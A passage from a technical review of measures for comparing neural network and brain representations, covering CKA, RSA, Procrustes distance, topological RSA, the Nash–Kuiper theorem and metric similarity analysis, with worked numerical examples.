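For the four arrows, CKA is 20/(2.83 × 8.25), or 0.86. The 20 is the sum of the squared singular values, 4² + 2², whereas the Procrustes distance uses their plain sum, 4 + 2. Both measures summarise the same matrix, but CKA gives more weight to the directions in which the activations vary most. Harvey and colleagues also linked the two families of measures by showing that a simple transformation turns the Procrustes score into Bures similarity, which compares tables.

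Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the neuroscientists' method of tabulating distances within each system and comparing the tables. Researchers can choose both the kind of distance and the way to compare the tables. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues, in *Relating Representational Geometry to Cortical Geometry in the Visual Cortex*, tried 14 combinations. Even with squared straight-line distances in both tables, the choice of comparison has a large effect on the four arrows:

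| How to compare the two tables | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.90 |
| Cosine after centring both tables | 0.86 |
| Pearson correlation over the six pairs | 0.56 |
| Spearman rank correlation over the six pairs | 0 |

The rank correlation is zero because the two tables match on the east–west pair but differ on the north–south pair. East and west are far apart in both layers. North and south are among the pairs furthest apart in layer X but are the closest pair in layer Y.

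The second row equals the CKA score, and this is no coincidence. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA largely coincide once RSA includes centring. A later version, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), states the conditions. If K is the table of dot products and D the table of squared distances, then

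- Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred K. The factor of −2 appears for both layers and cancels in the cosine. The equivalence therefore requires squared distances, centring and the cosine. It does not cover the rank correlation that RSA traditionally uses.

Centring can also change a similarity score. Williams gives an example with three inputs and two units in which CKA is zero but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest uncentred score possible for three points in a plane. He argues that centring fixes this inflation, but leaves whether centring is desirable in general to further research.

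Some results depend less on these choices than others. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that both CKA and a version of CCA grouped recurrent networks by architecture. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* uses RSA and reports consistent results with a rank correlation and with CKA. Acosta and colleagues used each measure to compute distances between 11 visual areas, then compared these with the areas' physical distances along the cortex. The fit varied least from person to person for shape metrics, but the comparison included four people, so it is weak evidence for preferring shape metrics.

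A published score is hard to interpret without the details of its calculation. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as one of the most widely used measures, and Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) count at least 12 variants of it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that the usual estimates correct for the bias from having a limited number of inputs, but not for the bias from recording only some of the neurons.

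### What each measure ignores

| Measure | Shift of the whole layer | Rotation or reflection | Rescaling of the whole layer | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | Ignores | Ignores | Detects | Detects |
| Procrustes angle | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Detects |
| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Detects |
| RSA with straight-line distances and a cosine or correlation | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Detects |
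| CCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |

The table assumes that the researcher subtracts each unit's mean before using Procrustes or CCA. A common version of RSA, which defines dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two activation patterns, does not fit any row because it subtracts each pattern's average across the units, which a rotation can change.

None of these measures ignores bending, so all of them can report a difference between a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up.

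### Where the intrinsic information is lost

A complete table of straight-line distances contains all of the intrinsic geometry of a set of points. Centring the squared distances recovers the dot products, and two sets of points with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves intrinsic geometry unchanged. If the inputs lie close enough together, the table also gives the metric G, because the squared distance between two neighbouring inputs is approximately δᵀGδ, where δ is the small difference between them, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note.

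Three short straight-line distances in activation space are enough to find the metric G at one input, as the arrow from the previous section shows. Turning the arrow by 0.01 radians moves the activations by 0.03, lengthening it by 0.01 centimetres moves them by 0.05, and doing both moves them by about 0.0748. The squares of these distances, divided by 0.0001, are 9, 25 and 56. The first two are the diagonal entries of G. Subtracting them from 56 leaves 22, and half of that, 11, is the off-diagonal entry.

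A CKA score of exactly 1 on densely sampled inputs implies that two layers have the same intrinsic geometry, up to an overall scale. But a score slightly below 1 can occur despite large proportional changes in short distances, because the score compresses two tables of squared distances into one number and such changes barely affect the tables. On a ring of radius 1, arrows 10 degrees apart are 0.17 apart. Doubling that distance changes its entry in the table by 0.09, while lengthening the distance between opposite arrows by 5%, from 2 to 2.1, changes its entry by 0.41.

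Suppose one layer has a single unit and gives four inputs the activations 0, 1, 20 and 21. Another layer gives them 0.45, 0.55, 20 and 21. The first two inputs are ten times as far apart in the first layer as in the second, which could determine whether later layers can tell them apart if there is noise. But the linear CKA score is 0.999 and the Procrustes angle is under 2 degrees, because the long distances between the two clusters dominate both measures and are nearly the same in both layers.

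CCA discards some of the information before it computes the score. If layer Y put all possible arrows on its ellipse, the activations would move twice as fast when the arrow turned near north as when it turned near east, so G would vary from 1 to 4. Whitening removes this difference, so CCA gives the ellipse and the circle a perfect score however many arrows the researcher adds.

### Topological RSA

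If long distances hide short ones, an obvious remedy is to limit the long ones. Lin and Kriegeskorte do this in topological RSA. They choose a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, and replace each distance d by

- 0 if d is at most l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u,
- 1 if d is at least u.

The lower threshold is meant to suppress noise in small distances. The upper one removes differences between inputs that the layer already separates well. Another variant uses the shortest path through links between inputs less than u apart, much as Beshkov and colleagues did with their mouse recordings.

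In a constructed example with 40 points, Lin and Kriegeskorte compared figures of eight that cross themselves with ones that narrowly miss crossing. The ordinary distance table mostly reflected whether the figure was flat or bent. The table of shortest routes responded strongly to the crossing, because a crossing creates shortcuts between many pairs of points. The drawback is that the shortest route between two inputs depends on which other inputs the researcher included.

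The researchers also tested whether the thresholds help to recognise corresponding parts of different brains and networks. In the brain test, 24 people looked at 62 images while a scanner recorded activity in eight visual regions. The researchers matched the table of distances for each region of one person to the most similar average table from the other people. The best thresholds were at the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances, but many other settings did about as well, including ones close to ordinary RSA. Settings that kept only the shortest distances did significantly worse.

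In a similar test, the researchers used ten training runs of a nine-layer image classifier and tried to recognise the same layer in another run. The thresholds again gave no significant advantage, and with enough added noise, tables that kept more of the full geometry did better. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological RSA matched ordinary RSA with much less information but did not outperform it.

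The poor results for the shortest distances provide little evidence about the pullback metric, so they are only weak evidence against intrinsic geometry. Even the closest pairs among the 62 pictures of faces, objects and places are very different pictures, and the distance between them is not a small step along a manifold.

### CKA with a narrow kernel

CKA can also limit the influence of long distances by replacing the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the straight-line distance between two activations and σ is the kernel's width. The kernel is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for activations many widths apart. Williams shows that this version of CKA is equivalent to a form of topological RSA with centring, in which the transformed distance is 2 − 2k. This distance rises smoothly with d and levels off at 2.

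Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that if the inputs are dense and the kernel is very narrow, CKA depends only on the two pullback metrics, G and G′. The argument runs as follows:

1. The numerator of CKA adds up the product of the two layers' kernels over all pairs of inputs. The product is exp(−(d₁² + d₂²)/2σ²), where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two layers. Centring adds terms that become negligible as σ shrinks.
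2. Only neighbouring inputs still contribute, so one can replace d₁² by δᵀGδ and d₂² by δᵀG′δ. The product becomes exp(−δᵀMδ/σ²), where M = (G + G′)/2 is the average of the two metrics.
3. For a fixed input, summing over its neighbours is now a Gaussian integral. With m input coordinates, its value is σᵐπ^(m/2)/√det M.
4. Summing over all inputs gives an integral of 1/√det M over the input manifold. The two terms in the denominator of CKA have the same form, with G or G′ in place of M, so the factors of σ and π cancel.

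The result is

- CKA = ∫ 1/√det((G + G′)/2) / √(∫ 1/√det G × ∫ 1/√det G′).

This version of CKA therefore measures intrinsic geometry, although it starts from straight-line distances. The derivation requires that distant inputs have different activations. If a layer winds a sheet k times around the same tube, each point coincides with k − 1 distant ones, and the score against the flat sheet drops to 1/√k even though the metrics are equal.

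The limit is also hard to reach with real data. The kernel has to be narrow compared with the bends in the shape but wide compared with the gaps between inputs. With m input coordinates, halving the gaps takes 2ᵐ times as many inputs. If the kernel is narrower than the gaps, every input resembles only itself. Both tables then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any two layers score a perfect 1.

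Even in the ideal limit, the score can be the same for a uniform rescaling and for a distortion that changes angles. Suppose the metric is the identity matrix everywhere for layer A, diag(c, 1/c) for layer B and cI for layer C. For layers A and B, the average metric has determinant (1 + c)²/4c and the separate metrics have determinant 1, so the score is 2√c/(1 + c). For layers A and C, the numerator is 2/(1 + c) and the denominator is 1/√c, which gives the same score. With c = 4, both scores are 0.8. Compared with layer A, layer C doubles all lengths and preserves every angle, while layer B doubles lengths in one direction, halves them in the other and changes most angles.

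The tie arises because each principal direction multiplies the score by √(2√λ/(1 + λ)), where λ is the ratio of the two layers' squared stretches in that direction. This factor is the same for λ and 1/λ, so the score does not distinguish stretching from compression. If the researcher set the kernel's width in proportion to each layer's typical distance, layer C would match layer A perfectly and this tie would disappear. But a network can also magnify some regions of its inputs and shrink others, and no single width per layer can correct for that.

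Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino attribute the problem to averaging the two metrics. They avoid it in metric similarity analysis (MSA) by comparing the metrics' relative stretches at each input. They also note that the quantity inside the CKA integral, unlike the integral itself, depends on the choice of input coordinates, so one cannot use that quantity to map where two networks differ.

In this formula, regions that both layers magnify contribute little to the score, because det M is large there and fewer inputs fall within the kernel's width. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that training a classifier magnifies areas near its decision boundaries. Narrow-kernel CKA would therefore give the least weight to the inputs that the classifier has learned to separate most strongly.

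## Representations that look alike but differ intrinsically, and the reverse

Two layers can have the same metric at every input but place the inputs at very different positions, or place them at nearly the same positions but have very different metrics. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate both cases with three ways of placing a rectangle of inputs in a three-unit layer. Each input has two coordinates, x between −1 and 1 and y between −1.27 and 1.27.

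### A plane, a Swiss roll and a swirled plane

The plane puts each input at (x, y, 0), so its metric G is the identity matrix everywhere.

The Swiss roll keeps y and winds x into a spiral. Equal steps in angle cover more distance further out on a spiral, so Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino space the inputs by distance along the spiral instead. Every small step then has the same length as on the plane, and G is again the identity. With their settings, the spiral makes one full turn while its radius grows from 0.19 to 0.44. Two inputs with the same y on the left and right edges are 2 apart on the plane but only 0.24 apart on the roll. (The scale factor printed in the paper's appendix would make the roll a quarter as long as the plane. These figures are for a roll of the full length.)

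The third surface stays flat, but its interior points move. Each point turns around the centre by an angle of s radians and moves outwards by a factor of 1 + 0.6s, where

- s = ((1 − x²)(1 − y²/1.27²))².

This quantity is 1 at the centre and 0 along the edge, so the edge stays fixed. The input (0.5, 0) turns by 32 degrees and moves outwards by 34%, to (0.57, 0.36). Small steps near this input become between 0.67 and 1.77 times as long, depending on their direction. Lines of constant x and constant y, which cross at right angles on the plane, cross here at about 41.5 degrees. At the centre, all small steps become 1.6 times as long and angles stay the same.

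This is the plane described as non-Euclidean in the section on the pullback metric, but it is flat. The swirl sends different inputs to different points, and the activations fill the same rectangle as before. Relabelling each point with the input that the plain plane puts there would make G the identity again.

The paper doesn't list scaled Procrustes distances for the three surfaces, but they can be calculated from the surfaces' formulas. The distance from the plane is about 0.21 for the swirled plane and 0.49 for the Swiss roll. The swirled plane is therefore closer by this measure, even though its metric differs from the plane's almost everywhere and the roll's metric is identical to the plane's. The roll's distance would be larger if the roll and the plane didn't have the same y coordinate, which accounts for more than half of the plane's variation.

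### The same lengths in a different shape

A longer sheet makes the mismatch in positions much larger. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compare a stretched plane, (kπx₁, x₂, 0), with a cylinder that wraps the same sheet around a tube k times, (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂). Both input coordinates run from −1 to 1. With k = 1, this is the rolled-up sheet of paper from the first section. Extra turns don't change lengths along the sheet, so G = diag(k²π², 1) in both layers.

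The scaled Procrustes distance is the sine of an angle whose cosine is S/(‖X‖‖Y‖), where S is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. With densely spaced inputs, one can replace all sums by averages:

1. The average squared length of the plane's activations is (k²π² + 1)/3, because x₁² and x₂² both average 1/3.
2. For the cylinder it is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, because every point is at distance 1 from the axis.
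3. The entries of XᵀY are average products of one coordinate from each layer. The average of kπx₁ sin kπx₁ is 1 or −1, depending on whether k is odd or even, and the average of x₂² is 1/3. All other entries are zero, so the singular values are 1 and 1/3, and S = 4/3.
4. The squared cosine is therefore (4/3)² divided by 4/3 × (k²π² + 1)/3, which equals 4/(k²π² + 1).

The distance is

- d = √(1 − 4/(k²π² + 1)).

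| Number of turns k | Scaled Procrustes distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.998 |

The largest possible distance is 1. The plane grows longer with every turn, but S stays at 4/3 because the cylinder stays on the same tube. Rescaling the plane cannot compensate, because position along the plane correlates less and less with position on the circle.

With two or more turns, inputs that differ by 2/k in x₁ have the same representation, which limits what a linear readout can recover. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino point out that a tightly wound Swiss roll would avoid this overlap. Adding a fourth unit with an activation of 0.3x₁ also avoids it. With k = 3, successive turns are then 0.2 apart, and the Procrustes distance from a plane with the same metric is still 0.96, so the large distance doesn't depend on the overlap.

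Surfaces differ in how freely they can bend without stretching. *Isometric Immersions and the Waving of Flags* explains that even a flat sheet has limited freedom in three dimensions. Its length-preserving placements generally depend on two functions of one variable, while an arbitrary placement depends on three functions of two variables. A closed surface with no negative curvature and no flat patch, such as a sphere, cannot bend smoothly at all. If two three-unit layers represent their inputs on smooth spheres and have equal metrics, their representations can differ only by a shift, rotation or reflection.

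One extra unit removes this restriction. Replacing a coordinate x with the pair (r cos(x/r), r sin(x/r)) leaves the length of every small step unchanged, because the pair moves around a circle of radius r at the same speed as x. This rolls up the whole three-dimensional space, including the sphere inside it. Hidden layers often have hundreds of units, so representations with equal metrics can still place their points very differently.

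### Small ripples and large changes in length

For the reverse case, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino start with a flat square of inputs between 0 and 1 and add fine ripples within its plane. Their map sends (x₁, x₂) to

- (x₁ + ε cos²(x₁/ε), x₂ + ε sin²(x₂/ε²), 0).

No point moves by more than √2 ε, so the Procrustes distance from the flat square tends to zero as ε shrinks. But the stretch along x₂ varies more and more, because the second coordinate changes at a rate of 1 + (1/ε) sin(2x₂/ε²), which ranges from −9 to 11 when ε = 0.1. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that the MSA similarity between the two layers tends to zero.

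When the rate is negative, the activations move backwards as x₂ increases. With ε = 0.1, this happens for about 47% of inputs, so the sheet repeatedly folds back over itself. A typical point in activation space then corresponds to about six different inputs. G also loses rank along the folds, where the rate passes through zero. The example therefore both changes lengths and merges inputs, and the low similarity might depend on the folds.

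A gentler ripple, which is not in their paper, has no folds. It sends (x, y) to

- (x + 0.9e sin(x/e), y).

The first coordinate changes at a rate of 1 + 0.9 cos(x/e), which lies between 0.1 and 1.9. Because this rate is always positive, different inputs produce different activations and G keeps full rank. Each point moves by at most 0.9e. If e = 0.01, that is 0.009, and the scaled Procrustes distance from the flat square is about 0.016.

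The MSA similarity is the ratio of the smallest relative stretch to the largest, averaged over the inputs. The stretch along y is always 1, so if the stretch along x is c, the ratio is c when c is below 1 and 1/c when c is above 1. As e shrinks, more complete ripples fit in the square, and the average over the square approaches the average over one ripple. The half of each ripple with a stretch below 1 contributes 1/2 − 0.9/π = 0.214 to the average, and the other half contributes 0.329. The similarity therefore tends to 0.54, even though the points of the two layers become impossible to tell apart by eye.

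If A replaces 0.9 as the strength of the ripple, the limit is 1/2 − A/π + arccos(A)/(π√(1 − A²)):

| A | Range of stretches along x | Limit of the MSA similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.54 |

A sine-shaped ripple of this kind cannot bring the similarity below 0.5 without folding, but other shapes can. Suppose the first coordinate follows a fine staircase with slightly sloping steps. Its rate of change is 0.05 on 90% of the inputs and 9.55 on the other 10%, which averages to 1. The MSA similarity to the flat square is then about 0.06, however small the steps. Such a layer almost rounds x to the nearest step, so a layer with very low similarity and no folds can still perform a recognisable computation.

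All these examples work because positions can be close even when derivatives are not. A zigzag path at 45 degrees to a straight road is 41% longer than the road, whether its teeth are a metre or a millimetre high. Shrinking a ripple's height and wavelength by the same factor brings the points closer to their original positions but does not change the slopes.

The Swiss roll and the cylinder have the same metric as the plane, even though their derivatives are not close to the plane's. At each input, the Jacobian of the roll is the Jacobian of the plane followed by a rotation, which cancels in G = JᵀJ. If this rotation were the same at every input, a single rotation would make the whole shapes match. On the roll it changes from input to input, and this change bends the sheet.

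### The Nash–Kuiper theorem

Suitable ripples can give a surface almost any chosen metric while keeping it as close as one likes to its original position. John Nash proved most of this result in 1954, and Nicolaas Kuiper completed it in 1955.

De Lellis and Székelyhidi (2019), in *On turbulence and geometry*, state the theorem for a smooth closed manifold of dimension n with a chosen metric g. It starts with a short map, which places the manifold in a space of at least n + 1 dimensions and makes its curves shorter than they are under g. For any given distance, however small, there is then a map that reproduces g exactly and puts every point within that distance of its position under the short map. The new map has continuous first derivatives, and if the original shape does not cross itself, neither does the new one.

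The two tori from the section on the pullback metric give an example. Shrinking the doughnut to a quarter of its size puts its stretches between 1/4 and 3/4, so it is short compared with the flat four-unit torus, whose stretches are all 1. By the theorem, there is a three-unit layer whose activations lie within 0.001 of the small doughnut's at every input, but whose metric is exactly that of the flat torus. The curvature argument that rules out a smooth flat torus in three dimensions does not apply to this new surface, because the usual definition of curvature needs continuous second derivatives, which the surface lacks.

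The proof adds ripples in stages. Inauen (2026), in *Flexibility of Codimension One C¹,ᶿ Isometric Immersions*, describes the steps:

1. Subtract the current metric from the required one. The difference is the missing squared length in each direction.
2. Write this difference as a sum of stretches that each act in a single direction. Three directions are enough for a surface.
3. For each direction, add a ripple with a high frequency ν. If the missing squared stretch is a², the height of the ripple is proportional to a/ν and its slope to a. A higher frequency makes the ripple lower without changing the length that it adds.
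4. Repeat with finer ripples, because the first set leaves a small error.

Each stage reduces the missing length by a large factor, so later ripples have smaller slopes and the first derivatives converge. The second derivatives are proportional to aν and can grow without limit.

Because the starting map must be short, ripples can add length but cannot remove it. De Lellis and Székelyhidi explain that if maps with metric g converge to a limit, the limit is short. A surface close to a given one can therefore have much longer paths, but its paths over any fixed distance cannot be much shorter. This is a weak restriction for measures that ignore overall scale, because multiplying any metric on a square by a large enough constant makes the flat square short compared with it. A surface close to a flat square can therefore have any metric up to scale, and the MSA similarity can be arbitrarily low.

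The units of many networks are smooth functions, and in three dimensions smoothness often rules out such surfaces. De Lellis and Székelyhidi note that the theorem fails for maps with continuous second derivatives, since a closed surface of positive curvature then has only one possible shape. An intermediate degree of smoothness requires the slope to change by at most a constant times dᶿ over a distance d, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Inauen reports that for surfaces in three dimensions the theorem holds when θ is below 1/3, and that closed surfaces of positive curvature have only one possible shape when θ is above 2/3. It is not known where between these values the change occurs.

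Wide layers have no such protection. *A Nash-Kuiper theorem for isometric immersions in a high codimension* (Zhao, 2025) describes a second result by Nash, in which the approximating maps are infinitely differentiable if the surrounding space has enough dimensions. For surfaces, Nash's bound was 17 dimensions, and Matthias Günther later lowered it to 10. A hidden layer with a few dozen units exceeds both. The second derivatives of these maps are finite but grow without limit as the maps get closer to the original shape.

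### How much real networks can ripple

A limit on the second derivatives, unlike smoothness alone, does rule out hidden ripples. Suppose the positions of two layers differ by at most h at every input, and the second derivative of the difference is at most M along a line. If the slopes differ by D at some input, then after a step of length t the difference in positions has changed by at least Dt − Mt²/2. This change cannot exceed 2h. Choosing t = 2√(h/M) gives

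- D ≤ 2√(hM),

provided that the line is long enough for such a step. If h is 0.001 and M is 1, the slopes differ by at most 0.06, so the metrics must be close too. To hide a difference in slope of 0.9 behind the same shift, M would have to be at least 200.

A unit with the S-shaped activation function tanh and an input weight of w has a second derivative of at most 0.77w². That derivative reaches 200 only if w is 16 or more. Several layers in sequence can reach 200 with smaller weights because their slopes multiply. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi studied random deep networks that pack very long curves into a bounded region, so strong folding and bending do not require a specially constructed example. But their result is for large random weights, so it doesn't show that training produces ripples.

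Noise can make fine ripples irrelevant. If the first unit of the rippled layer, with e = 0.01, has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then where the stretch is only 0.1, the Fisher metric implies that any unbiased estimate of x from one response has a standard deviation of at least 1. But ignoring the ripples and using the activation itself as the estimate gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a bias of at most 0.009. The ripples start to matter only when one averages about a hundred responses to the same input, which reduces the noise to roughly the height of the ripples.

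Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino relate the spectral ratio, which MSA averages, to how precisely a variable can be estimated from two probabilistic models. Their bounds apply to unbiased estimates that are as precise as possible, or to maximum-likelihood estimates as the number of samples approaches infinity, so they do not show that a large difference between metrics matters for a single noisy response. Ordinary artificial networks have no such noise in their hidden layers, so a later layer with steep enough slopes could respond to very fine ripples.

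The spacing of the inputs also matters. On a grid with gaps of 0.02, a ripple with e = 0.001 changes the distance between neighbouring inputs by at most 0.0018, or 9%. Measures that use only the sampled activations would barely change, but the Jacobian would show stretches from 0.1 to 1.9. MSA could give a similarity of 0.54 for a difference that has no effect on any later computation. One way to check for this is to recompute the stretches over finite steps, such as the smallest input change that matters for the task. This largely removes the effect of a fine ripple, but not that of the swirled plane.

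For brain recordings, researchers must fit a smooth function to the activity before they can compute a metric. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that the error in MSA is small if the slopes of the fitted functions are accurate. For example, if both true metrics are the identity and every slope is accurate to within 0.01, the error is at most 0.04. There is no such guarantee for a fit that is accurate only in position, because it may still have large errors in slope.

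The metric differences that researchers have found in trained networks are systematic. The stretching near class boundaries that Pellegrino and Chadwick found in a trained classifier, for instance, was absent before training. Either kind of measure could easily miss such a change if the stretched region is narrow. Suppose a layer takes a flat square with x and y between −1 and 1 and stretches x fivefold within 0.02 of a boundary at x = 0. Two inputs on opposite edges of this band go from 0.04 apart to 0.2 apart. Everything outside the band shifts by only 0.08, so the scaled Procrustes distance is about 0.07. The MSA similarity is also high, at 0.98, because the band contains only 2% of the inputs and the metrics agree everywhere else. A map of the spectral ratio over the inputs would show the band clearly.

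## Measures that compare lengths and angles along the manifold

A comparison of intrinsic geometry has to turn two metrics into one number at each input, then combine the numbers over all inputs. Metric similarity analysis (MSA), which Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino introduced, does this in six steps:

1. Choose inputs from the input manifold.
2. At each input, compute the Jacobians J and J′ of the two layers, using the same input coordinates for both.
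3. Form the metrics G = JᵀJ and G′ = J′ᵀJ′.
4. Find every number λ for which some input change v satisfies Gv = λG′v.
5. Take d = 1 − √(λmin/λmax), the spectral ratio distance.
6. Average d over the inputs.

Each λ is the squared length of a small input change in the first layer divided by its squared length in the second, so √λ is how much the first layer stretches that change relative to the second. Inputs that form a tiny circle on the second layer's surface form an ellipse in the first layer, and the similarity 1 − d is the ellipse's short axis divided by its long axis.

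If G is diag(4, 1) and G′ is the identity matrix I, the two values of λ are 4 and 1, so d = 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. The first layer doubles lengths in one direction and preserves them in the other. If G is 9I, both values are 9 and d = 0. The first layer triples all lengths, so the circle stays a circle.

Differences in angle also lower the similarity. The layer that represented the turning and growing arrow had 9 and 25 on the diagonal of G and 11 off the diagonal. Another layer could have the same two stretches at right angles, with G′ = diag(9, 25). The values of λ are then 1 + 11/15 and 1 − 11/15, and the similarity is 0.39. In general, if two layers agree on both stretches but the directions meet at an angle θ in one and at 90 degrees in the other, the similarity is tan(θ/2). In this example, θ is about 43 degrees.

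The two tori from the section on the pullback metric illustrate the last step. The metrics are diag((2 + cos b)², 1) for the doughnut and the identity matrix for the flat torus, so the similarity at an input is 1/(2 + cos b). It is 1/3 on the outer equator and 1 on the inner one, and it averages 1/√3, or about 0.58, over evenly spaced angles.

The spectral ratio also sets the estimation bounds mentioned in the previous section. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that if all units in both layers have independent noise of equal strength, the ratio of the two layers' smallest possible variances for an unbiased estimate lies between r(1 − d) and r/(1 − d), where r is the same for every property of the input. With diag(4, 1) and I, the first layer's smallest variance is a quarter of the second layer's for one coordinate and equal to it for the other.

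### Why rotations and coordinates do not matter

Rotating a layer's activation space replaces J with QJ, where QᵀQ = I. The metric becomes JᵀQᵀQJ, which is still JᵀJ. The researcher therefore does not have to align the layers before comparing them, and the layers can have different numbers of units.

A change of input coordinates does alter both metrics. If K converts small changes in the new coordinates into the old ones, the equation in step 4 becomes

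- KᵀGKw = λKᵀG′Kw.

If we multiply both sides by the inverse of Kᵀ and write v for Kw, we get Gv = λG′v again, with the same values of λ. So measuring the arrow's direction in degrees instead of radians changes the entries of both matrices but not d.

Unlike the distance at one input, the average depends on how the inputs are spread. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino weight the inputs by volume on the data manifold and assume that this matches the sampling density. In the previous section, a layer stretched x fivefold in a narrow band that contained 2% of the inputs, and the MSA similarity was 0.98. If half of the inputs fell in the band, the same two layers would have a similarity of 0.6.

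### The triangle inequality and estimation error

MSA satisfies the triangle inequality, so researchers can safely use it to cluster networks or draw maps of them.

1. In every direction, the stretch of A relative to C is the stretch of A relative to B times the stretch of B relative to C.
2. The smallest stretch of A relative to C is therefore at least the product of the two smallest stretches, and the largest is at most the product of the two largest. The similarity between A and C is at least xy.
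3. Since (1 − x)(1 − y) cannot be negative, 1 − xy is at most (1 − x) + (1 − y). The distance from A to C is therefore at most the sum of the other two distances.

For example, if the similarities are 0.5 and 0.8, the distance from A to C is at most 0.6, while the other two distances add up to 0.7. Averaging over inputs preserves the triangle inequality. MSA is only a pseudodistance, because different metrics, such as 9I and I, can be at distance zero.

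Errors in the Jacobians matter most where a layer hardly responds to some input change. Suppose the estimated rate of change is off by at most ε in every direction, and the smallest stretches in the two layers are σ and σ′. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that the error in the spectral ratio at that input is at most

- 2ε(1/σ + 1/σ′).

With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.04 for two identity metrics, as in the previous section. If both smallest stretches are 0.1, it rises to 0.4, which is too loose to be useful. The limit for the average over inputs is (2ε/c)(s + s′), where c is a lower limit on the largest stretch at any input, and s and s′ are each layer's average ratio of largest to smallest stretch.

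### Other distances between metrics

The spectral ratio is one of several ways to turn the values of λ into a distance. The Hilbert distance is log(λmax/λmin), and the affine-invariant distance is the square root of the sum of (log λ)² over all directions. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, derive a version of the affine-invariant distance that ignores overall scale, by rescaling the two metrics to make the distance as small as possible. All four distances are zero for two equal metrics. The table compares several metrics with the identity:

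| Metric | Spectral ratio | Hilbert | Affine-invariant | Affine-invariant after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| 9I | 0 | 0 | 3.11 | 0 |
| diag(4, 1/4) | 0.75 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| diag(10,000, 1) | 0.99 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 6.51 |

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prefer the spectral ratio because it doesn't depend on scale and stays between 0 and 1, but they note that MSA could use the other distances. The spectral ratio is 1 − e^(−h/2), where h is the Hilbert distance, so at a single input the two distances rank pairs of layers in the same order.

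However, the average spectral ratio and the average Hilbert distance can rank layers differently. Suppose layers A and B differ by a relative stretch of 2 to 1 at every input, while layers A and C have equal metrics at 90% of inputs and differ by 10,000 to 1 at the rest. C is much closer to A than B is by the average spectral ratio (0.10 against 0.50), but further away by the average Hilbert distance (1.84 against 1.39). The choice between the measures depends on whether a near-total collapse at a few inputs should be able to outweigh agreement everywhere else.

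Both the spectral ratio and the Hilbert distance use only the two extreme directions. With ten input coordinates, a layer that doubles lengths in one direction has a spectral ratio distance of 0.5 from the identity, and so does a layer that doubles them in five. The rescaled affine-invariant distance is 1.32 for the first layer and 2.19 for the second. Ignoring the other directions makes little difference on the two-dimensional manifolds of most MSA experiments, but on a manifold with many dimensions one unusual direction can determine the score.

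### Magnification that MSA misses

Because the spectral ratio removes scale at each input separately, MSA is unaffected by any magnification that is equal in all directions, even if its strength varies from input to input. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino call this conformal invariance and consider it a natural extension of invariance to a layer's overall scale. It has a serious drawback, because two layers can have an MSA distance of zero even when their intrinsic geometries differ.

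Suppose the inputs (x, y) fill a disc of radius 1, and let q = x² + y². One layer leaves the disc flat, at (x, y, 0). Another bends it into a hemisphere, at

- (2x, 2y, 1 − q)/(1 + q).

The second layer stretches all small steps at an input by a factor of 2/(1 + q), which is 2 at the centre and 1 at the edge. This preserves every angle, so the MSA distance is zero, even though the hemisphere has twice the area of the disc and a Gaussian curvature of 1 instead of 0. The earlier torus layer that replaced the angle a with a + 0.5 sin a has an MSA similarity of only 0.73 to the original, although both layers form the same flat surface. MSA compares angles and relative stretches at each input, but not lengths at one input with lengths at another.

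This matters for classifiers, since Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that training magnifies areas near decision boundaries. MSA detects this magnification if a layer stretches inputs more across the boundary than along it, but not if it stretches them equally in both directions. Comparing the volume elements as well recovers the missing information. On a two-dimensional manifold, MSA and the ratio of the volume elements at each input together capture all the information in the values of λ.

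On a one-dimensional manifold there is only one λ, so the MSA distance between any two layers is zero. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino accept that the measure is uninformative there. It could not distinguish the logarithmic timeline that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2 small from an evenly spaced one. For a curve, comparing √G itself is simpler, for example by the share of the curve's length that each decade takes up.

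### The inputs and functions that MSA needs

To compute a Jacobian, a researcher needs the network as a function and coordinates for the inputs. Software can differentiate an artificial network automatically, and Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino report that MSA took about as long to run as other measures. With brain recordings, the researcher must first fit a function to the data, which usually requires dense sampling, while RSA and CKA work with sparse samples.

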